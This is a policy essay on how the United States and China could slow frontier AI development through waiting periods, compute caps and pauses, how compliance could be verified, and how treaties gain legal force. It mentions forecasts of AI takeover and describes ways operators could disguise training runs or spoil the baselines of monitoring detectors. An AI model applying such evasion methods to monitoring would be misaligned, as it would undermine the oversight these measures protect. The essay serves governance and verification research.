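Both governments would need the same test for which models have to wait. Amodei's rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which is open to dispute. A company could release ten updates, each 5% better than the last, and end up with a model 63% better without ever having to wait. A compute threshold is clearer, but it exempts small models. Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 exempts models below 10^25 FLOP, and that a new model of that size can probably already beat the older, larger ones that companies could use during a wait of several months.

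The two countries would also have to agree on when the wait begins. Under SB 27, it begins at the last change to the model's weights, so a company that kept adjusting a model would keep restarting the wait.

The hardest thing to measure is what the model is doing. A researcher who asks it to fix a program could be working on a safety test or on the next frontier model, and some experiments serve both purposes. The detailed version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) plan would have companies record who or what started each computing job, the chips it used, and the model or data involved. The companies would then separate capability research from everything else and might publish the totals every two weeks for outside auditors to check. Dean and Larsen count research that improves both safety and capabilities as capability research, but admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

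A waiting period does not limit compute, but it still requires records of how compute is used. Without them, a company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. American and Chinese companies also use different chips, so their governments would need a common unit to compare the records. Each country's laboratories would have to let someone the other government trusts see what their staff work on.

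A rule that covered only the developer's own staff would leave another gap. If the developer sells its new model during the wait, other companies can use it for AI research from the first day, so a Chinese laboratory could build on an American model before the Americans who made it could. Two countries would probably have to restrict this use by customers too, or delay sales, which would make the wait much more expensive.

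### Cheating under a cap, a pause and a speed limit

The three measures differ in how much a country gains by cheating, how soon others would find out, and how well each limit holds up as algorithms improve.

| | Gain from cheating | How soon cheating would show | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute cap** | A much larger model than any rival has | Possibly only after the run, and later if the chips are hidden | The cap weakens about threefold a year unless research stops |
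| **Pause** | All the progress made while rivals stand still | Quickly if chips must be off, slowly if they still serve customers | Small if the pause covers research, otherwise a jump when it ends |
| **Speed limit** | A head start of weeks or months on each new model | Slowly, mainly through records inside the company | Small, unless the rule exempts models below a compute threshold |

Cheating is most tempting under a pause or a strict cap. A country that secretly continues at full speed for six months gains six months of progress on rivals that have stopped, but only two months on rivals that have slowed to two-thirds of full speed. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would use 100 times as much compute as the largest legal run, and might be enough to win.

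A speed limit is the hardest of the three to check, because a breach involves the same chips, buildings and people as legal work. But it may need less checking, because a smaller gain from cheating can be deterred with a lower chance of detection. In the earlier game, a penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of detection were enough to cancel a gain of 2. With the same penalty, a gain of 8 would require a 40% chance. A speed limit loses some of this advantage if a country can cheat on one model after another, because each breach makes the next model arrive sooner.

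An order to switch the chips off is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors don't need records of what the chips are doing. But it would end the services that hospitals, banks and more than a billion other users rely on. A pause that lets companies keep serving customers is much more acceptable, but inspectors would have to distinguish chips that are serving customers from chips that are doing research, much as they would under a limit on the pace of self-improvement.

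A pause that stops only large training runs lets researchers keep improving their algorithms on small models. When the pause ends, they can apply everything they have learned to one enormous run, and progress may jump. This is another reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too.

### Whether to stop, slow down or carry on

Those who want a halt doubt that anyone can tell in time when to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a government that waits for proof of danger may act too late. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in November that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If that forecast is right, a 60-day wait is far too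 short.

Advocates of pacing reply that researchers need capable models to learn from. Amodei likens slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic and others also hope that AI can do much of the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues think this might work but would be an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy.

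Other critics expect any such limit to fail. The trade-press essay *What if Anthropic is right* (2026) points out that the only evidence of a breakthrough may be new software on existing hardware. This is a stronger objection to a speed limit than to a cap on training, since a very large training run still needs thousands of chips. RAND researchers modelled the choice to accelerate and concluded that incentives would keep favouring speed until there were coordination mechanisms based on a shared understanding of the dangers. This supports building such mechanisms, but it also suggests that governments which disagree about the risk will not keep to a limit for long.

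Another objection is that slowing down gives up enormous benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo some useful capabilities. About 60 million people die each year. On the very optimistic assumption that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of the 8 billion people alive today. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A 30-year halt would have to reduce that risk by about 11 points.

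That calculation ignores future generations, whose inclusion would favour caution, and assumes the benefits would arrive at once. It still helps explain the disagreement. On these numbers, someone who thinks the risk is 25% and that a long halt would remove most of it should support the halt, while someone who puts the risk at 5% should not, but might well support a delay of a year or two.

A laboratory may also be able to reduce the risk without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. In the model, this cut a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowered the chance by less than one more percentage point. A company could move computing power from customers to safety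 research without waiting for rivals, since its models would arrive on the same dates and it would lose only some of its sales. But even the remaining 14% is more than the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

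## Checking that other countries comply

If the United States and China both promise to keep every training run below 10^24 FLOP, each needs to know whether the other is complying. A penalty deters cheating only if the cheating is likely enough to be detected. A country can collect some evidence on its own, but for the rest it needs the other side to share information voluntarily or agree to admit inspectors.

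### What a country can see from outside

Satellites can find most very large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small a site can be before each method of finding it fails. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

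A government can also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an undersea training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites could probably follow the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. Aircraft provide more detail than satellites, and electricity records can reveal a steady heavy load, but a rival can close its airspace and withhold its records.

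Tracking chips may be easier than searching for secret buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Many chips are already in use, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If 1% of those, about 10,000 chips, were in one hidden building and were about as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

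Intelligence agencies can look for such a building with spies and intercepted messages. This needs no consent either, but a treaty can make it easier. In the 1972 SALT I agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal what they were there to check. A similar rule for AI would make disguising a data centre a breach in itself, whatever its chips were used for.

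### What the other side can volunteer

A government can publish a list of its large data centres, invite foreign experts to visit one, or let them test a model. It can do any of these without a treaty and stop whenever it likes.

Visits by invitation can also show whether the measuring equipment works. American and Soviet officials argued for years about how to measure underground nuclear explosions. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country measured one explosion at the other's test site. In 1990, a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests took effect, with new rules for measuring them on site. The engineering company Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, cites this experiment as a model for AI verification. Researchers from the two countries have started to work on AI verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier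 AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two sides could develop verification tools that both trust.

Voluntary measures are weak because the host decides what to show, and can list ten data centres while leaving out an eleventh. But the list still gives foreign intelligence agencies a specific claim to check, and a government that leaves out a site will find it harder to explain the omission as a misunderstanding.

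### Six layers of checking

Inspectors with a right of access can check much more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that they would have to confirm:

- The declared work really took place as described.
- It followed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large hidden data centres.

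A country that cheats will do so on whichever claim inspectors check least well. The report therefore proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Signed records of the code, data and models each chip used | Limited versions exist, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them | Inspectors have to trust the chip's maker |
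| **Network taps** | Copies of some of the data that chips exchange | Prototypes | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Signs that chips did more work than the operator declared | Early trials | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Reports from staff who know of a breach | Usable soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
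| **Interviews** | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Usable soon | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Clues to any violation, including hidden sites | In use | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Security features inside the chips would give the most exact record of what the chips did, but neither the US nor China could easily rule out a back door in a chip made by the other's suppliers. Fixing a flaw might mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because they are separate, simpler devices that both governments can take apart. But they observe the chip only from outside, so inspectors have to infer what it was doing.

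Technical checks for hidden sites depend on tracking each chip from the factory onwards, or on using chips that block forbidden work. Staff can report a hidden site directly, and they can also report tampering with technical checks, since someone has to design the false sensor or carry the chips out of the building.

Whistleblowers offer less protection when a project needs fewer people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft. Suppose 200 people know about a breach, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, that chance falls to 18%.

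Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they expect determined states to get around the technical layers until researchers have improved them. Scher and Thiergart also found that most of the methods they reviewed were years from ready, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, inspectors could already visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test a more advanced device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, in less than two years. It would save samples of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with.

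### How to check a ban on research

The 2025 draft agreement bans some AI research as well as large training runs, and research leaves fewer traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two well-known models. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s. No known detection method could find every cluster of that size.

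The paper lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, and five at the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. The 28 measures range from search warrants and full-time auditors to sting operations, in which an agent offers a researcher a job on a fake secret project.

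Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Both methods are available now, and so are interviews and having several employees sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher who reports a secret state project would also need somewhere safe to live, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

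For declared laboratories, Scher favours AI systems that read code and monitor how people use models, alerting a human only when they find something suspicious. These systems still need development, partly because inspectors must be sure that the reviewing AI sees all the code and that nobody has tricked it. Scher also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening. Scher is uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify, and worries most about a secret data centre where AI agents do the research, since such a project might need almost no human experts.

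### Tests in 2026

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether monitoring can recognise AI training that an operator tries to disguise. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) has since begun to test this. The researchers measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software correctly distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work 97% of the time. They then disguised training in four ways. Under three of the disguises, an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training, although the disguise being tested was new to it.

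Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work, so that anything else sets off an alarm. The detector caught all 188 sessions of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

But this detector has to learn from recordings of the operator's own chip, and a dishonest operator can spoil them. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while they make the recordings. Both studies used only one chip, and Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

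Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical, rather than try to recognise them, by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, while separate groups of chips that answer customers' questions have little to exchange. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this on two machines with two chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte per second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering questions did. A limit of one megabyte per second made training impractically slow, even with a training method designed for slow connections that cut the traffic about a hundredfold. Better methods may eventually work within such a limit. The limit also slows the initial loading of a model onto the chips, so inspectors would have to allow for that.

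Larger trials are under way. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of H200s that copies network traffic and reruns samples of the work to see whether the results match. It reports that a start-up, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes both failures and successes.

One country could afford to fund some of this work alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre's computers. A demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, according to the Oxford summary of the design.

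The power tests would do little to verify compliance with a waiting period before a new model may do AI research. Doing that research and answering customers are both inference, the ordinary use of a trained model, so inspectors would still need records of the model's tasks, which are far more sensitive than power readings.

### Following one data centre through a check

Suppose American inspectors visit a declared data centre in China with 10,000 chips as fast as the H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a 30-day month. A training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about a tenth of that capacity, so the inspectors have to account for at least nine-tenths of it to rule out a run over the limit.

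The inspectors start with the chip register. The factory has reported every chip's serial number, and each later owner has reported where the chip went. The inspectors pick 50 of the 10,000 numbers at random and look for those chips. If the operator has secretly moved 1,000 chips elsewhere, the chance that all 50 are still there is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 100 are missing, the chance that all 50 are there rises to about 61%, and the inspectors would have to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and install cameras to show whether anyone removes chips between visits.

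Next, the operator declares that 85% of the chips' capacity that month went to serving customers and 10% to small, permitted training runs, and that the rest went unused. The details include valuable code and private data, so they go to a separate computer cluster that both countries guard. The Americans supply and run the machines, while the Chinese control what leaves the room. Ideally, the cluster reveals only whether the declaration is correct.

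The cluster then tests the declaration using a random sample of traffic copied by network taps and power readings from sensors. It repeats some of the declared work, for example by running the next few training steps from a saved copy of a half-trained model and comparing the result with the operator's. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends combining taps, sampling and repeated work because engineers could add them to existing data centres quickly.

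Finally, the inspectors add up the computation they can account for. If that comes to 96% of the month's capacity, the other 4% is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too little for anyone to have done a whole forbidden run on these chips that month.

However, the operator could have done part of such a run. It can save an unfinished model and continue next month, and at 4% a month it would pass the limit in the third month. The inspectors therefore need to keep a running total. They also need to compare data centres, because several sites could each contribute a small share to the same run. A site with 100,000 chips would be much harder to clear, because 1% of its monthly capacity is enough for a run at the limit.

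### What would stay uncertain

Even a perfect inspection of one building can't show whether a country has others it hasn't declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had this problem in Syria. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which international inspectors saw removed from the country and destroyed. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's organisation found the Syrian government responsible.

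Inspectors will also get results they cannot interpret. A strange power reading may come from a hidden training run, a faulty sensor or a new kind of customer. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then inspecting more closely, and only later using a temporary shutdown. Each step takes time, and a country that is cheating can continue in the meantime.

Even a confirmed result covers only what the rule measures, and a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP may still be dangerous.

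### Why inspectors need a law behind them

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest precedent for AI inspections, because it also sends foreign inspectors into private companies whose work is mostly harmless. It took effect in April 1997, and an organisation in The Hague carries out the inspections. Members must let the inspectors interview staff and see records. Any member can also request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. As Scher notes, no country has ever requested one. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the country that makes it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

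Inspectors need legal immunity, because otherwise a government could accuse them of espionage and arrest them for finding something embarrassing. The convention gives inspectors much the same protection from arrest as diplomats, and protects their papers and samples too. A country can reject particular inspectors in advance, and the head of the organisation can lift an inspector's immunity. Immunity would make AI companies more afraid of losing secrets to foreign inspectors, and that fear is a strong reason to let guarded computers do most of the checking.

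People who talk to inspectors also need protection. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more documents and data related to national security. An engineer in Shanghai who answered an American inspector's questions about a data centre could be breaking that law unless Beijing made an exception.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution limits searches of private premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the right of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm to turn away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. A treaty cannot remove this right, because the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements do not free the government from the Constitution.

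Congress dealt with these problems for chemical weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government has to get an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. That could be difficult if the suspicion came from a Chinese spy and Beijing did not want to reveal its source to an American judge. The Act also exempts companies' confidential information from public records requests and lets companies sue the US government for harm the inspectors cause. Inspections of American companies began only in May 2000, three years after the convention took effect.

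The Act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention gives members no such right. The Senate approved the convention on the condition that samples taken in the United States not be sent abroad for analysis. If the United States attached similar exceptions to an AI agreement and China copied them, each government could keep inspectors out of the data centres the other most wanted to see.

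The convention also allows hosts to cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before a challenge inspection. That is reasonable at a chemical plant, where inspectors can still test the air and the pipes, but in a data centre it would hide most of the evidence. An AI agreement would have to specify which records the host must show inspectors, and national laws would have to require companies to produce them.

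### Whether partial checks are enough

One view is that verification requires rivals to accept too much intrusion for too little assurance. Foreign devices placed next to a country's most valuable computers could be used for spying or sabotage. Some of the methods on Scher's list, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, would also help a government that wanted to watch its critics. Even with these measures, a hidden site could escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

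But rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Missiles are easier to inspect than AI, since an inspector can measure a container without learning how the missile inside works. The guarded computers in the data-centre example are meant to protect secrets in a similar way, but no government has yet relied on them in an agreement with a rival.

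Governments can also choose rules that they are able to check. In 1963, talks on a complete nuclear test ban broke down partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. They then agreed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory.

On the other view, verification does not have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that it was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant cheating in time to respond. By that standard, a few hidden chips matter only if they can change the balance between the two countries. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, a secret site with 1,000 H100s, probably too small for satellites to recognise, would need about eight years to train it. To train it faster,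 a country would need a much bigger site, with more chips missing from the register and more people who might talk.

Partial verification therefore looks good enough today for a limit on the largest training runs, provided governments have a chip register and access to the known sites. It will not be enough for long. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same model to a third each year, then two years from now the secret site could train it in under 11 months. Baker and colleagues accept that states probably cannot prevent such violations forever. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. That could work for a slowdown of a few years, but a halt lasting decades would also depend on the research ban, which is much harder to check.

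## What legal force adds: ratification, penalties and withdrawal

Inspectors can report a hidden data centre, but governments then have to decide how to respond. If the United States and China have only a political agreement, each can complain, retaliate or do nothing. A treaty can settle much of the response beforehand, though it usually takes longer to negotiate, and states can still break it or leave.

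### What binding form can add

A US president who inherits a political agreement on AI can drop it on the first day in office without breaking any law. A treaty would bind that president until the United States withdrew under the treaty's terms, which usually takes months. A public declaration can also bind a state, but it doesn't oblige a rival to do anything in return.

A treaty can also require governments to pass laws that bind their companies. After the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban gases that destroy the ozone layer, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite. If the United States left an AI treaty, American companies would still have to obey the law Congress passed to implement it until Congress repealed that law.

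The treaty can also help a government defend its law. In 2010 the tobacco company Philip Morris took Uruguay to an international tribunal over its rules on cigarette packets, including very large health warnings, and in 2016 the company lost. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the World Health Organization's tobacco convention was extremely important to Uruguay's defence. A country that kept a foreign company's AI model off its market might face a similar claim, and a treaty requiring the ban would help the country win.

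Treaties often set up a standing body that can act between summits. The 2025 draft agreement gives final authority to a council that would start with two members, the United States and China, and act by consensus. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. That council decides most questions by majority. Eight countries could therefore lower the compute cap against American and Chinese votes, so it is hard to imagine either government signing.

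A treaty can also fix penalties before anyone has broken a rule, and make leaving a public act that a government has to explain. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts only one withdrawal in 50 years, by North Korea, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets any member leave. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

### Slow talks, weak terms and rigid text

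American and Russian negotiators began work on New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in spring 2009, and it took effect about 22 months later, in February 2011. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap on training compute that took as long would be out of date by the time it took effect, because developers could stay within it and still train models that would have needed seven or eight times as much compute when the talks began.

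Governments can move faster when they have prepared in advance. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere in less than two weeks, and it took effect in October. They had been arguing about test bans since 1958, so most of the preparation was done. Officials could prepare an AI treaty in the same way, by agreeing early on how to count FLOP and how inspections would work, and leaving the final decision to their leaders.

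Treaty talks may fail or produce a treaty too weak to be useful, and any benefits arrive late, according to the article on the tobacco convention. Each extra country in the talks may also want an exception. A framework convention postpones this problem by leaving the hard terms to later protocols.

Treaties can be hard to change once they are in force. The NPT's members have never amended it, and it still defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft allows changes to its main articles only if every member accepts them, or if the council recommends them and nobody objects within 90 days. Scher and colleagues would let the council amend the whole agreement by consensus. That would be much quicker, but the United States and China could rewrite the duties of a hundred other countries, whose parliaments may not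 want to ratify on those terms.

### When an American president needs Congress

Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 senators can block a treaty. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 in favour and 51 against, and approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26.

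The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation. This needs a simple majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can often force supporters to find 60 votes. Congress approved the 1972 American–Soviet freeze on missile launchers this way, but asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. If Congress approved an AI agreement, it might well attach a condition about keeping the American lead in compute.

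Presidents also make executive agreements on their own authority, such as the hotline memorandum of 1963. All these forms bind the United States under international law, but an agreement that never went through Congress has less support at home. President Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump left it in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026.

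Section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code restricts the president's choice. No action based on an act of Congress may "obligate the United States" to cut or cap its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, except through a treaty made with the Senate's consent or an agreement that Congress authorises by further legislation. The rule dates from 1961. It covered any limit on armaments until Congress added the condition about military significance in 1994.

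The rule still leaves a president some room. A political agreement does not "obligate" the United States, so George H. W. Bush could promise to scrap thousands of warheads in 1991 without a vote. The rule also refers only to actions taken under an act of Congress, so a president who relied on constitutional powers alone might argue that it doesn't apply. American courts have mostly avoided such disputes.

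Later changes to a treaty may be easier to approve than the treaty itself. A Justice Department opinion, reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site, concluded that Congress can authorise the president to substantially modify American duties under an earlier treaty, even one on arms control. An AI treaty that the Senate had approved with 67 votes might therefore not need 67 votes again each time its limits changed.

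### Which AI limits would restrict armaments

The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter defines arms control as covering "armed forces and armaments of all kinds". This broad definition doesn't settle whether a language model is an armament, because armies and accountants use the same models. The table gives a plausible reading for some of the measures under discussion, assuming the two governments made them binding.

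| Measure | Would it limit armaments? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | No | It requires warnings and leaves every weapon in place |
| **Tests before commercial release** | Probably not | The rule is about products, and military models could be exempt |
| **60-day wait for private developers** | Arguable | The delay is short, but the armed forces buy these models |
| **Human approval of nuclear launches** | Arguable | It restricts how forces use a weapon, not how many they have |
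| **Ban on autonomous weapons** | Yes | It takes away a type of weapon |
| **Cap of 10^24 FLOP for everyone** | Probably | It would deny the armed forces any new model above the cap |

The arguable cases matter less than they seem to, because the president needs a law to restrict private developers anyway, and Congress could approve the agreement in the same bill. The rule on armaments has more effect on promises that a president could carry out by ordering the armed forces to comply, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. To make that promise binding, a president might have to win the votes of 67 senators or get Congress to pass a law. A joint statement requires neither, which helps explain why leaders choose one.

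### How China ratifies a treaty

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. It has roughly 170 members and usually meets every two months. China's president then ratifies the treaty in line with the committee's decision. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, political treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law must go to the Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many others. An agreement that capped training at Chinese companies would almost certainly need the Standing Committee's approval, and the committee would probably have to pass or amend a law as well.

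In China, the ratification vote is rarely an obstacle because the Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand. The Standing Committee approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, and that day Xi Jinping and Barack Obama handed over both countries' documents at a ceremony in Hangzhou. But when the leaders prefer to wait, ratification can be delayed for decades. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it.

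A US Senate vote for a treaty is better evidence that the commitment will last than a Chinese vote is. A treaty that wins 67 senators nearly always has support in both parties, so it has a better chance of surviving an election. The Chinese leadership does not need to win that kind of support. It could probably bind its laboratories to a treaty within weeks, but it could release them just as quickly.

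### How much treaties change behaviour

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on it, searching 11 databases and screening 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Among design choices in these areas, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better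 results.

The poor result for oversight may not apply to AI verification, because oversight can mean a committee that reads governments' reports about themselves, which is very different from inspectors counting chips. The review also covered only treaties between more than two countries, so it leaves out the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Some treaties may have shown no effect because too few researchers had studied them well.

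Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, possibly because negotiators weakened the terms until everybody could accept them. This favours starting with the United States and China alone. Effects were also larger when measured from the signing of a treaty rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that the social pressure of negotiating and signing may have more effect than the legal duty that follows. If so, a political agreement could bring some of the same benefit much sooner.

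The evidence on the NPT is more favourable. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that, of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link. Simply comparing members with non-members proves little, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are happy to join. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by matching members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to ratify. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14%. If those rates held for ten years, about 50% of non-members would pursue them at least once, compared with 11% of members.

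As CSIS points out, researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to hide that aim. Still, hidden differences between the matched countries would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

The NPT's record is surprising because the treaty lacks many features of effective international institutions, as Kaplow notes in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022). American pressure may be part of the explanation. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. No country has similar leverage over the United States or China.

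In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. The more a treaty requires, the more a member gains by cheating, and the stronger the penalties have to be. If 50 countries promised to publish a yearly report on AI safety, nearly all of them might do so without slowing any developer.

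They were replying to lawyers such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who thought that most breaches come from vague wording or weak administration, and that help works better than punishment. Each side may be right about different countries. A small state that overlooks an unregistered cluster may only need engineers, but a government that hides 100,000 chips from inspectors is breaking the treaty deliberately.

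### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a legally binding treaty, but it restrains developers very little. Its duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each member may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet in use.

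The convention is even weaker on bans. Members must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes this assessment and decides no ban is necessary has fully complied. Members report to one another on what they have done, but the convention has no penalties, and a member can leave with about three months' notice.

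The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, and could do so without promising any new rules for OpenAI or Google. On paper, even the companies' voluntary Seoul pledge requires more of developers, because it includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below set thresholds.

The convention is meant to protect people from abuses such as unfair decisions by a government's software, and it may help with that. But a campaigner who asks only for a "binding treaty on AI" could get one like this.

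### Penalties for members

Members of a trade treaty can partly enforce it themselves. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against each other for breaking commitments. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to withdraw concessions of similar value. Human-rights treaties lack this mechanism because no government would respond to abuses abroad by mistreating its own citizens.

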